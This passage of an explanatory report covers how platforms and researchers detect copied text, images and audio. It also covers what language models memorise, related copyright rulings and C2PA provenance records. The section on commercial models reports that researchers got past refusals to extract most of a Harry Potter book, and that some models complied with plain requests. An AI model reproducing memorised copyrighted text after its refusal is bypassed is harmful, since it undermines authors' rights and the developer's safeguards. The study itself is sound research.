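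The chance of finding a text is above 99.9% at a similarity of 0.8 and about 22% at 0.42. Engineers can choose groups that catch more texts with middling scores, but this requires more comparisons. No grouping finds a text that scores 0. Mukherjee and Chang point out that tests for verbatim repetition of training data also miss paraphrase, and would score a model that paraphrased a copyrighted work as novel.

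### Perceptual hashes for images

A perceptual hash is a code that changes only slightly when a picture changes slightly. One common kind shrinks the picture to a grid of 9 by 8 grey squares and records, for each pair of neighbours in a row, whether the left square is brighter. That gives 64 yes-or-no answers. If a row begins with brightness values of 40, 60, 55 and 90, its first three answers are no, yes, no. Brightening the whole picture by 10 leaves them unchanged.

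The software compares two pictures by counting the answers that differ. Unrelated pictures differ in about 32 of the 64, while a compressed or resized copy usually differs in only a few. Mirroring the picture changes most of the answers, and heavy cropping can change many. A generator that redraws the same scene from another angle produces an entirely new pattern.

Near-duplicate images are common because people resize, compress and reshare what others have posted. *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) reports that AI detectors can score two versions of the same picture very differently. The researchers got better results by combining the scores of all the near-duplicates, taking image quality into account, than by relying on the earliest posted version.

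### Content ID

Audio and video fingerprints apply the same idea to recordings. A typical audio fingerprint records the strongest frequencies in each moment of a song and the gaps between them. A clip matches if enough of these frequencies appear in the same order and with the same spacing.

YouTube runs the best-known system of this kind, Content ID. YouTube's *How Content ID works* explains that copyright owners supply audio and visual files, and the software compares every upload with them. When it finds a match, it makes a claim on the owner's behalf. The owner can block the video, take advertising revenue from it or just track its views, and can choose differently for each country. Owners can also set how long a match must be, in time or as a percentage, to trigger a claim, and can send doubtful matches to a person for review.

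Content ID, YouTube's automated matching system, accounted for 99.43% of copyright actions on the platform in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. Content ID claims rose 14% to a record 2.5 billion in 2025, as Van der Sar (2026) reported in *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*.

Some uploaders try to avoid a match by shifting the pitch of the sound, mirroring the picture, putting a frame around it or changing its colours. YouTube says that its Content ID software must keep adapting to such tricks without catching works that are merely similar, and admits that the software can miss brief uses. In the second half of 2023, owners made about 3.7 million claims by hand, compared with just over a billion automatic ones. But the manual claims include only copies that an owner noticed.

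*Out of Tune?*, an outside test by Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, found far more misses. They privately uploaded several thousand videos, and Content ID failed to flag 45% of those it should have flagged. They considered the technology advanced and mainly blamed YouTube's rules about who may use it. To qualify, an owner needs exclusive rights to a substantial body of original material that people often upload. An essayist with one popular piece would not qualify, so Content ID would have no file of hers to compare with uploads.

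Even a complete database would not cover new performances of existing music. Audible Magic, which sells matching software, describes the problem in *Zones of Distinguishability*. A cover version, a live performance or a song in an AI-cloned voice shares no audio with the original recording, so the company has a separate product that compares tunes and lyrics. Copying is easier to detect in music than in prose, because a tune keeps its intervals when someone moves it to another key. The flood script keeps the order of events and the argument, which are much harder to turn into a fingerprint.

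Diab (2026), in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, announced on December 4 that YouTube would add a tool to scan the site for AI-simulated versions of participating artists' voices. An artist who gets a match could request removal or leave the video up. The tool would protect a singer whose voice someone clones for a new song, which ordinary fingerprints can't do. It would not help a songwriter whose lyrics someone else paraphrased.

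Content ID would not match the flood video either, because the poster filmed himself speaking in his own voice. Meta's planned "script detection" for Instagram might have caught him if he had read the essay aloud word for word.

### Comparing meaning

Mukherjee and Chang compared pictures using lists of numbers called embeddings. Models can also compute embeddings for text, and passages with similar content get similar lists. Software usually treats each list as an arrow and compares two lists by the angle between their arrows. A score near 1 means that the arrows point in nearly the same direction. A paraphrase that replaces "climbed" with "rose" can still score high, because the model learns that people use the two words in similar ways.

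Someone still has to choose the score above which two texts count as a match. Suppose the lightly edited flood sentence scores 0.95 against the original and the paraphrase scores 0.85. A local reporter who never saw the essay writes "Floodwater destroyed the bridge overnight", which scores 0.87. A threshold of 0.90 misses the paraphrase, and one of 0.80 catches it but also flags the reporter's sentence. A better model might not separate the reporter's sentence from the paraphrase, because they mean almost the same thing and even a perfect measure of meaning should give them almost the same score.

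Whole essays offer more to compare than single passages. Two people writing independently about a flood will probably choose different details and order them differently, while a chatbot's paraphrase may follow the original paragraph by paragraph. The question is whether the software can detect that similarity in details and order when the texts share a subject.

Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) ran a competition to detect paraphrased copying, described in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*. They built 78,038 pairs of scientific papers with similar content. In about 54,000 pairs, they used one of three language models to paraphrase paragraphs from one paper and put them in the other without credit. Some of the prompts told the model to share as few words with the source as possible. In about 19,000 pairs, the model only reworded some of a paper's own paragraphs,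 without copying from the other paper. They left the remaining 5,000 or so pairs unchanged.

The competing programs had to find the plagiarised passages and match each one with its source. The table gives results for two of the four entries and for four comparison methods that the organisers ran.

| Method | Copied text found | Flagged text that was really copied |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping word sequences (2012 software) | 8% | 59% |
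| Word-overlap filters, then a trained classifier | 12% | 53% |
| Embeddings from Llama, a general language model | 36% | 23% |
| Averaged word embeddings (best overall entry) | 50% | 48% |
| Embeddings from Qwen2, a general language model | 57% | 32% |
| Embeddings from Linq, a model built for search | 82% | 58% |

Embeddings clearly find paraphrases that word matching misses, but they also raise many false alarms. For every 100 pages of copied text, Linq would find 82 and flag about 59 pages that nobody had copied. The entry with word-overlap filters used them as a quick test before its more careful classifier. Greiner-Petter and colleagues suspect that the filters threw out too many pairs before the classifier could examine them.

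The Llama and Qwen2 results are worse than the table suggests, because both methods flagged innocent rewording more often than plagiarism, Llama about twice as often. All four entries flagged innocent rewording less often than plagiarism. Greiner-Petter and colleagues think the papers in each pair were so alike in subject that the Llama and Qwen2 embeddings could not distinguish shared topics from plagiarized paragraphs.

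Performance also dropped when the organisers ran the programs on plagiarism cases from the 2012 competition. Linq found 45% of the copied text. The old word-sequence software found only 35%, but 99% of what it flagged was copied. A threshold that suits one collection of texts may not suit another, which is a problem for a platform that hosts many kinds of writing.

Real enforcement would also be harder than the competition because copying would be rarer. About 70% of the competition's pairs contained copying, but most videos about a flood don't copy a particular essay. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 flood videos paraphrase it, and a program catches eight of them while wrongly flagging just 1% of the rest. It would flag eight people who copied and about 100 who didn't. A platform could use such a program to choose which videos a person should review, but not to cut someone's pay automatically.

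### Finding a source that nobody has named

The competitors had the source. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) examines how much harder it is to detect copying without it.

Gupta and Pruthi first asked 13 specialists to search for the sources of 50 research proposals and papers written by AI systems. The specialists found that 12 of the 50, or 24%, copied an earlier method outright or took a significant part of one without credit, and the earlier papers' authors agreed. The share was 36% when cases where Gupta and Pruthi could not reach those authors were included. One proposal followed a published method step by step but renamed its parts, calling a "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". Reviewers in a previous study had read that proposal without noticing the copying, because they were rating its novelty and had no reason to look for a source.

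Telling specialists to presume plagiarism might lead them to see too much of it. In four cases, the source's authors lowered the similarity rating by at least two points on a five-point scale. The 24% includes these corrections, so it is more reliable than the specialists' first ratings.

Gupta and Pruthi then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, disguise 480 published papers as new proposals and tested several ways to detect the copying. When they gave a language model both the proposal and its source, it detected the plagiarism about 89% of the time. When the model had to find the source with an academic search engine, the rate fell to 51% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o probably had an advantage because it had written the disguised versions. The commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin and the research tool OpenScholar detected no plagiarism in a smaller set of 36 proposals.

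The gap between 89% and the lower figures shows that searching for the source is harder than judging two texts side by side. But every proposal in the test was plagiarised, so a program that always answered "plagiarised" would have scored 100%, and the test doesn't measure the rate of false accusations.

The models were also from 2024 and could run only a limited number of searches. Newer ones can search for longer and read more of what they find, so they would probably do better. But Gupta and Pruthi's test was easy in one respect, because each proposal came from a single published paper. An essay in a small newsletter may not appear in any search index, and a script that blends five essays has no single source to find.

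People can't reliably detect paraphrased copying either. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which paraphrases by models with up to 175 billion weights fooled both human readers and plagiarism software. The largest was the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and models have become much better writers since.

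### Copies of part of a picture

Image embeddings have the same threshold problem. One embedding model, SSCD, is trained to give a picture and its altered copies similar lists of numbers. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) used it to compare 100,000 Stable Diffusion images, made from real users' prompts, with about 400 million training images. About 1.2% scored above 0.5 against some training image, the paper's threshold for possible duplication. Some of these scored high only because they had a simple texture, like that of a plain blue sky.

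A score for a whole picture can also hide a copied detail. If someone generates a new street scene with a famous logo on one shop, the rest of the street dilutes the match. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AMCR*, designed a system for this case. (AMCR stands for Assessing and Mitigating Copyright Risks, and the system also rewrites risky prompts and steers the generator away from protected images.)

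AMCR checks a generated picture against a protected one, which someone must first supply. An image generator starts from noise and removes it in steps, guided by the prompt. AMCR adds noise to the protected picture and has the generator remove it again, so that it can compare the two pictures at the same step. It selects patches of the new picture using the generator's attention maps, which record how strongly each patch relates to each word of the prompt. It turns these patches into an embedding and compares this with every patch of the protected picture, giving the most weight to the closest match. If the score exceeds a threshold, AMCR treats the new picture as infringing.

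Yin and colleagues tested AMCR on D-Rep, a set of 4,000 images that people had rated for how closely each resembled another picture. AMCR classified 73.5% of the images correctly, compared with 43.1% for SSCD. AMCR also scored higher on F1, which penalizes both missed copies and false alarms, with 0.574 to SSCD's 0.501.

The improvement in accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The simplest method, which compares pictures pixel by pixel, had an accuracy of 28.6% and an F1 of 0.443, which implies that it flagged almost every image that wasn't a copy and that copies probably made up about 30% of the test. A program that never flagged anything would then have been right about 70% of the time. Assuming that 30% of the images were copies, AMCR found roughly 60% of them, and slightly more than half of its flags were correct.

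The second test, on images from the LAION-5B collection, shows a smaller gain in accuracy, from 57.3% for SSCD to 59.3%. For the pixel method, Yin and colleagues report an accuracy of 30.7% and an F1 of 0.573, which can't both be right under the usual definitions, because F1 can't exceed 0.47 at that accuracy.

AMCR also suits a developer better than an artist. Yin and colleagues describe a copyright owner who finds a suspicious picture, but their method needs the prompt and the steps the generator took to make the picture. An artist who finds a finished image online would usually have neither.

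### What the essayist could expect to find

A platform that holds a copy of the flood essay can easily find a repost that changes a few words, with little risk of error. The same is true of a re-uploaded photograph or a film clip with a new border, if the platform has the original and the uploader hasn't altered the copy too heavily.

If the essayist finds the video herself, or a reader tells her about it, a language model could compare the paraphrased script with her essay and point out the passages that correspond. Otherwise, the copying will most likely go unnoticed. A broad search by meaning has the best chance of finding it, but it would also turn up work by the local reporter and anyone else who wrote about the bridge.

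Someone who finds a match still has to work out who copied whom. The scores described here can't help, because they are the same in both directions. The two flood sentences share 5 of 12 sequences whichever came first. A high score would also be expected if both writers had worked from the same newspaper report.

YouTube's *Content eligible for Content ID* bars copyright owners from submitting karaoke recordings, sound-alikes, production loops or public-domain recordings to its matching software. If a producer could submit a drum loop that hundreds of musicians use, the software would match all their songs, even though none of the musicians had copied the producer.

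Dates help only somewhat in showing who made a work. YouTube runs a "legacy scan", which compares an owner's new file with videos uploaded before it. This makes sense for a record label that joins late with an old catalogue, but it means the file behind a claim can be newer on YouTube than the video it matches, so the order of arrival doesn't prove who made the work. Elsewhere on the internet, the earliest copy can be hard to find, and a thief may post a work on a large platform before its author does.

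For pictures, traces of editing may give some evidence of which one was made from the other. *EditTrack* (2025) describes a way to test whether someone made a suspicious image by editing a particular original with AI. The method repeats the editing process to capture the traces an editor leaves, and tries to identify which editor was used. Because it needs both pictures, it can help settle a dispute over suspected copying but cannot find copying that nobody suspects.

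With text, the best evidence usually comes from outside the similarity score. The essayist could produce dated drafts or notes from the night of the flood. A copied mistake would be even better, because it can work like the fictitious listings Rural planted in its directory. If the essayist gave the wrong year for the bridge's construction and the script repeats it, the poster will struggle to explain why. A chatbot may well keep the wrong year even if it changes every sentence.

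## What models reproduce, and when courts call it copying

The man who made the flood video gave the chatbot the essay to copy. Even without being given a text, a model can reproduce one it memorised during training, and the user may not know that the words are someone else's.

Researchers usually measure memorisation through extraction, which means getting a model to output text from its training data. A failed attempt doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorised the text, because another prompt might have worked. The figures come from deliberate attempts to recover particular works. Researchers have rarely studied how often ordinary users receive copied text by accident, according to the law professor Mark Lemley and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026). Both have worked on measuring memorised books.

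### Books in open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and calculate the exact probability it gives to each next word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, did this for 14 models and 200 books. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated ebooks that several developers have used for training. The researchers cut each book into overlapping 100-token passages, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and calculated its chance of continuing with exactly the next 50.

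The chance that a model produces a particular 50-token run is the product of the chances it gives each token. If it gave each correct token a 90% chance, it would produce the whole run about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). The researchers counted a passage as memorised if the chance was at least 0.1%.

Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, for example, had memorised about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, but nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Passages that Llama had at least a 1% chance of reproducing covered 91% of the Harry Potter book, compared with 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey. When the researchers gave Llama just the opening words of the Harry Potter book, it generated almost the entire text. According to Lemley and Cooper, the result was a 99.2% match with the original, and most of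 the differences were in formatting or American spelling.

The researchers also tested the Llama models on books published after training ended, which the models could not have memorised. The likeliest passage of one such novel had a probability of about one in ten quadrillion, leaving aside copyright notices and popular quotations. Chance therefore can't explain the Harry Potter result.

The 200 books are not a fair sample of publishing, because the researchers picked half of them by hand and included many famous titles. The results still suggest that models are unlikely to copy the flood essay this way. Models tend to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, and an essay from a small newsletter might appear there only once.

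### Books in commercial models

Companies that sell access to a model can train it to refuse requests for copyrighted text and can filter its output. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied a short piece of a book's opening, asked for the exact continuation, and kept asking for more. Two models refused at first, and the researchers had to get around this. They counted only near-exact matches of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book.

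The table shows their results for the first Harry Potter book.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Refused at first? | Cost of the follow-up requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | Yes | $1.37 |

The models' results in the table aren't directly comparable, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text. They tried 13 books, and most attempts recovered 10% or less. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but produced more when the researchers restarted at each chapter. As a check, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four companies had finished collecting training data, and none of the models could continue its opening.

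A reader has little reason to pay $120 and defeat a company's safeguards to get a book that costs far less in a shop, so the Claude result is weak evidence of lost sales, though good evidence of memorisation. The Gemini and Grok results are harder to dismiss, since those models complied with a plain request. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### How long a match has to be

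The usual minimum for claiming extraction is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) used a minimum of five words and reported that commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books after extra training on other books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, disputes this figure. The experimenters had given the models a detailed summary of each excerpt, asked 100 times for a passage in the author's style, and counted every matching run of words, wherever it appeared in the book.

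Suppose a summary of the flood essay reads "During the night the river rose and a bridge was lost". A model that had never seen the essay might write "The river rose in the night", which matches six consecutive words of the original. The experimenters discounted five-word runs that were already in the summary, but this summary shares no five-word run with the model's sentence, so they would count the match as memorised.

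Cooper's criticism is convincing. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the paper reported that the model had covered 20–51% of the book, yet no output shared more than 20 consecutive words with the excerpt it was based on. The experimenters also didn't repeat the test on books too new to be in the training data, so nobody can tell how much of the 85–90% came from chance and from the summaries. Cooper has his own measures to defend, but anyone can check these points. He accepts that the experiment also produced real copies, including one of about 460 words. He published his criticism partly because people involved in copyright lawsuits were asking to cite the paper.

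### Plots and characters

A 37-word minimum guards against coincidental matches, but it also excludes every paraphrase. Ahmed and colleagues noticed that models often kept writing about a book's characters and events after they stopped reproducing its text. GPT-4.1 produced no text from *A Game of Thrones* that met the 100-word minimum, but it wrote a scene in which the character Ser Waymar fights the Others, the book's icy monsters, and dies in the snow.

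Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *CopyBench*, measured this kind of copying by asking models to write original stories from an opening based on an event in one of 118 copyrighted novels. They compared each story with a list of about 20 events from a study guide to the novel. A story counted as copying events if it included more than five from the list, and as copying characters if it named more than three of the novel's characters who were not named in the prompt.

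Larger models copied more. From the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 to the 70-billion-weight version, the share of stories that copied events rose from 2.3% to 6.9% (the paper's abstract gives 5.9%), and the share that copied characters rose from 4.5% to 15.6%. In a separate test asking for the next 50 words of a passage, near-exact copying rose from 0.2% to 10.5%.

These percentages depend heavily on the chosen thresholds, and giving a model an opening taken from the novel makes it more likely to reproduce later events. A model could also have learned the plot from reviews and study guides without memorising the novel. That may matter little to the novelist, since a story with her characters and plot competes with her book however the model learned them.

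Style is harder still to measure. Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, had a language model score outputs for their similarity to protected works in features such as narrative voice, character and plot. Training small Llama models further on translated historical Dutch literature raised their scores on every feature related to infringement. Training the models to forget the works lowered the scores but left some similarity. The models also showed some similarity before the extra training, so a score alone can't prove that a model learned anything from a particular book. Scharrenberg and Sun say legal experts still need to check how the scores relate to infringement.

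### What developers do about it

Developers can start by removing duplicates from the training data, since repetition makes memorisation more likely, but this doesn't remove quotations that appear inside thousands of otherwise different documents. Microsoft did not train its Phi 4 model on whole copyrighted books, but when Cooper and colleagues tested it on one, it could reproduce the well-known passages that the book quoted, including verses from the King James Bible, which it had presumably learned from other sources.

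A filter can also block known text while the model is writing. In the version Chen and colleagues tested, software rules out any next word that would complete a run of words found in a protected collection. Suppose a filter blocks six-word runs from the flood essay, and the model has written "The river rose in the". The filter rules out "night", so the model might continue with "dark and took the bridge". The new sentence changes one word and keeps the essayist's image of the river as a thief. Chen and colleagues found that this kind of filtering reduced word-for-word copying but not the copying of events or characters.

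An exact-match filter will also miss translations and any work that nobody has added to the collection. Blocking shorter runs of words would catch more light rewording but start to interfere with ordinary English. A broader filter could also block facts that anyone may repeat. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the larger Llama 3 model copied more and also answered more questions about the books correctly, which suggests that copying and useful knowledge are hard to separate. *ISACL* (2025) describes software that tries to predict from a model's internal state whether it is about to leak protected text, but its predictions were less accurate when the leak was a paraphrase.

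Refusals depend on the model recognising what the user wants. They may stop someone who asks for a chapter of a famous novel, but they do little for a user who asks for a story about a flood and unknowingly gets someone else's. They are also inconsistent. GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later complied with the same one. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't make the people who download them use its filters.

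Programmers have another option, because many software licences allow copying on conditions such as giving credit. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot can compare its suggestions with public code and link to the matching files and their licences. The programmer can then follow the licence or write something else. Linking is more useful than blocking a suggestion, but links appear only when the code matches closely, so code that Copilot has restructured may come without one.

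### The American test

Copyright owners in the United States rarely have direct evidence of copying, so they usually have to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to its protected expression. Training records can prove access if the owner can obtain them.

To judge similarity, a court first sets aside facts, ideas and stock elements, then compares what remains. If little remains, the copyright is thin, as it is for many photographs. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* contrasts news reports, which get thin protection, with novels, whose characters and narrative structure stay protected even when someone rewords the text. As a court explained in 1930, if copyright covered only the literal text, a plagiarist "would escape by immaterial variations". The flood essay falls between news reports and novels.

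The 37-word minimum has no legal force. A model might memorise a long copyright notice without infringing, because the notice contains no protected expression, but a much shorter passage could infringe if it reproduced enough of an author's creative wording.

American appeals courts also test for substantial similarity in different ways. The court covering California compares the works' objective features and then asks how an ordinary audience would respond. The court in New York has asked whether the defendant took too much of what pleases lay listeners. Neither test gives developers a numerical threshold for a filter, and no American court has yet applied either to an AI output in a final ruling. Even a substantially similar output might qualify as fair use, though Cooper and colleagues think this is less likely for outputs than for training.

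### American rulings so far

In June 2025, two federal judges in California held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* that training a language model on books was fair use. Neither ruling permits companies to output the books. Ahmed and colleagues note that the plaintiffs in both cases had not offered persuasive evidence that the models could produce copies of their work. The judge in *Kadrey* also stressed that the plaintiffs had not proved harm to the market for their books, so other authors could still try to prove it. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over its use of pirated books.

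The models had memorised almost none of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by the lead plaintiff in *Kadrey*. J. K. Rowling would have had much better evidence. Cooper and colleagues argue that such differences between books make it harder for authors to sue as a single class, while the Harry Potter result weakens companies' claim that models keep only statistics.

Authors suing OpenAI in New York have got further with claims about outputs. In October 2025, the judge refused to dismiss their claim that some of ChatGPT's responses were substantially similar to their books. One of the responses he considered was a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones*. Under that reasoning, a summary can infringe copyright without repeating a sentence from the book. But the judge has not decided whether the responses infringed, and OpenAI can still argue fair use.

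Courts have been less receptive to the broader claim that everything a model produces is a derivative work of its training data. A California judge dismissed such a claim against OpenAI in 2024. In May 2026, a New York judge did the same in *Justice v. Uncharted Labs*, a case against the maker of the music generator Udio. As in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the artists' case against the makers of image generators, plaintiffs have to point to outputs that resemble their work.

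### Munich and London

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled that the outputs infringed copyright and that the model did too, because it had memorised the lyrics. Scharrenberg and Sun explain that it did not matter to the court whether the model stored the lyrics as text or as probabilities. The court also held that the European exception for text and data mining, which allows some copying for computer analysis, did not cover memorisation. It held OpenAI responsible rather than the users, because OpenAI had chosen the training data and the model's design. The case is under appeal, according to Lemley and Cooper.

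That same month, the High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion about a different model, the image generator Stable Diffusion. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the judge held that the model was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs because its weights did not store them. Getty had dropped its copyright claim over outputs during the trial.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court had evidence that a simple request would produce particular lyrics, while Getty's case concerned a collection of images so large that each one had little influence on the weights. But the courts seem to disagree about whether a pattern of probabilities can count as a copy.

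### Is the model itself a copy?

Hacohen and Elkin-Koren, who proposed scoring how common a work's elements are, argue with three computer scientists in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that courts should judge outputs, not models. They point out that a model may memorise material that copyright doesn't protect, such as a phone number or a book title. A model can also copy without memorising any particular work, such as when an image generator draws a recognisable Super Mario in a pose that appears nowhere in its training data.

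They also doubt that extraction reveals a copy inside the model. A PDF is a copy because standard software can open it, but an encrypted PDF whose key nobody has arguably isn't, even though it holds the same information. They think extraction is less like opening a file than recovering a deleted one, because the person doing it brings effort and knowledge of the work. They compare it with reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, which doesn't prove that the brain contains a copy. They also cite an American case about remote video recorders, in which the court held that the subscribers who chose what to record had made the copies.

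Lemley and Cooper reply that the brain comparison mistakes the source of the output. Reconstructing a picture from a brain scan requires a separate system that supplies much of the picture, whereas in extraction the tested model generates the text itself. Careful experiments also rule out the prompt as the source. Lemley and Cooper add that models have memorised many creative works, not mainly generic material. They too want a rule about outputs, but they doubt that American law already contains one, because courts have rejected the idea that a copy must communicate something to someone.

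Lemley and Cooper's answer depends on the model and the work. They think a court would probably find a copy of the Harry Potter book in Llama 3.1 70B, which reliably produces it from a short prompt, but not a copy of *Sandman Slim*, which nobody could extract. Other works fall between these, coming out only once in hundreds or thousands of tries. They compare a model in this middle case to a set of ingredients rather than a finished dish. Microsoft Word contains every letter needed to write *Harry Potter*, but nobody would call it a copy of the novel.

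The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest, because both care about how easily someone can retrieve the work. If a few words are enough to produce a whole novel, the model behaves much more like a PDF than an encrypted one. The argument against treating models as copies is stronger for the works in the middle. (Lemley has represented defendants in *Andersen*, *Kadrey* and *Bartz*, though he had no clients in July 2026.)

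Calling the model a derivative work instead doesn't avoid the problem, because American courts generally require a derivative work to be substantially similar to the original. In *Kadrey*, the judge called the claim that Meta's models were derivative works of the authors' books "nonsensical."

Whether a model contains a copy of a work matters most when its weights are open. If the weights contain a copy of a novel, everyone who downloads them makes another copy, even if they never ask the model about the novel. Courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, and plaintiffs have asked for this. Removing one book from a trained model is very difficult and may damage its other abilities. A company might still avoid liability by showing that the copy is too hard to extract to matter, or that keeping it is fair use.

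None of this would help the flood essayist much. If no model has memorised her essay, no model is a copy of it, and she would have to sue over the script. The poster generated the script from a prompt that contained her whole essay, so she could easily prove access if he kept his chat history.

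## Signed records of origin: C2PA and Content Credentials

The man who paraphrased the flood essay could delete his chat history, and with it the easiest proof that he had used the essay. Supporters of provenance records want such evidence to stay attached to the file. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which publicly calls them Content Credentials. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the group built on earlier projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft.

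### How a record is built

C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the technical specification, explains how a device or program builds a record. The device or program first writes a set of statements, called assertions, such as the camera model or the location. The first action listed in the file's history must be either creating the file or opening an existing one.

Another statement must contain an exact hash of the content, which ties the record to one version of a picture. The record usually sits inside the file, so the tool leaves the record's own bytes out of the hash.

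The tool then writes and signs a list, called the claim, that contains a hash of every statement. The signer produces the signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If a forger changes the location in a record, the hash of that statement will no longer match the one in the claim. If he also updates the claim to match, the signature check will fail, and he can't produce a new signature without the signer's secret key.

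A signature shows only that someone with a particular key signed the claim. To connect the key to a known product, the signing tool attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for the key's owner. C2PA publishes a trust list of authorities that issue certificates for hardware and software. Verification software marks a record as "valid" if the signature is sound and the certificate was in force, and as "trusted" if the certificate also leads back to an authority on the list or another that the user accepts. Someone with a certificate from an unlisted authority can therefore make a valid record but not, by default, a trusted one.

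A record normally stops being valid when its certificate expires. To prevent this, the tool can get a time-stamp from an independent service, which lets someone confirm years later that the certificate was valid when the tool signed.

Since 2024, C2PA's own trust list has covered products rather than people. A tool can include a name that a photographer types in, but it should list the name separately as information the signer doesn't vouch for. A record may therefore be strong evidence of which camera model took a picture but weak evidence of who was holding the camera, which is mostly what matters in copyright law.

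### One photograph from camera to feed

Suppose the essayist photographs the wrecked bridge with a camera that supports the standard. The camera records its own details and, if she allows it, the location. It adds a thumbnail and a hash of the picture, signs the claim, and embeds the whole record in the JPEG file.

At home she opens the picture in an editing program and uses an AI tool to remove a traffic cone. The program checks the camera's record, copies it into the new file and writes a second record. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), which follows the newer version 2.4, sets out what the second record contains. The first action is "opened", with the camera's photograph as the parent file. The second is the edit, with the time, the name of the software and a code for the type of AI involvement. The codes distinguish pictures made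 entirely by a model from photographs altered with one. The program can also mark which region the AI changed. Platforms could use this detail to avoid Meta's mistake in 2024, when it put "Made with AI" on photographs with tiny retouches.

The editing program then hashes the new picture and signs with its own certificate. The camera's signature is still valid, because nobody has altered the camera's statements. But the camera's hash no longer matches the picture, because the cone has been removed, and nobody can check that hash without the original file. The program therefore records whether the photograph matched its record when she opened it. Anyone who sees only the finished picture has to rely on the editing program for the result of that check.

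She then uploads the picture to a platform, which shrinks and recompresses it. This changes the file, so the editing program's hash no longer matches either. A platform that supports the standard could list her upload as the parent of the smaller version and sign a third record. If it only copied the old record across, checking software would report a mismatch. Most upload paths strip the record, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, and a screenshot does the same. If someone saved a copy of the record in an online database, software can sometimes recover it by matching a fingerprint or a watermark.

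### Ingredients

To find out what a work borrowed, an enforcer would look at its "ingredients", the list of files that went into it. Version 2.2 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* defines three kinds of ingredient. A parent is the file that the new work modifies, and a component is one of several parts of the work. An input is something that a user or program fed to a process such as an AI model.

When an ingredient has its own record, the tool normally copies that record into the new file, so a collage can carry the history of every picture in it. The entry can also specify which part of the ingredient the maker used. C2PA's example is ten seconds of audio from a longer video.

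This would help with the licensed compilation of flood clips. If the residents' clips had records and the channel's editing software supported the standard, a reviewer could see that the video consisted of existing clips. The list wouldn't show that the residents had agreed, but YouTube's test doesn't depend on permission.

For generative models, inputs matter more than components. C2PA's 2026 guidance describes a "recipe" of prompts, reference images and settings, and covers references to training data. If Midjourney had attached a full recipe to Jason Allen's image, it would have included the prompts he declined to give the Copyright Office, unless he had removed the recipe. A recipe could also help people measure whether one work depends on another.

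However, the list covers only what the tools declare. A company can describe its model as private and disclose only its type. A user can tell the software not to copy an ingredient's record into the new file, and a program may summarise part of a long history. If an ingredient has no record, the tool can declare that it came from an AI model, but the reader must rely on the signer's claim. C2PA recommends that every list of actions state whether it is complete, but that statement also comes from the tool that wrote the list.

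The standard also does not detect borrowing that happens outside a supporting tool. If a person looks at a painting and copies it by hand in a drawing program, the program would record a new drawing with no ingredients, because the person never opened a file of the painting.

### The flood script

Version 2.3 extended Content Credentials to plain text by storing the record in invisible characters. A chatbot company could therefore attach to the flood script a record listing the poster's prompt, including the essay, as an input. If he copied one paragraph out of the script, the record would fail its check, and the checking software might warn that the text looked like a fragment. If he retyped the script, even word for word, the new copy would have no record.

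He then films himself reading the essay. A phone that signs video could attach a record of which device captured the footage and when. The record could be entirely accurate, but it would contain nothing about the essay. A reviewer might even count it in his favour, as evidence that he made the video himself.

The essayist could sign her essay before publishing it. With a trusted time-stamp, the signature would show that the text existed by a certain date. That would help her in a dispute over who wrote first, but it wouldn't help her find the video.

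### Who signs

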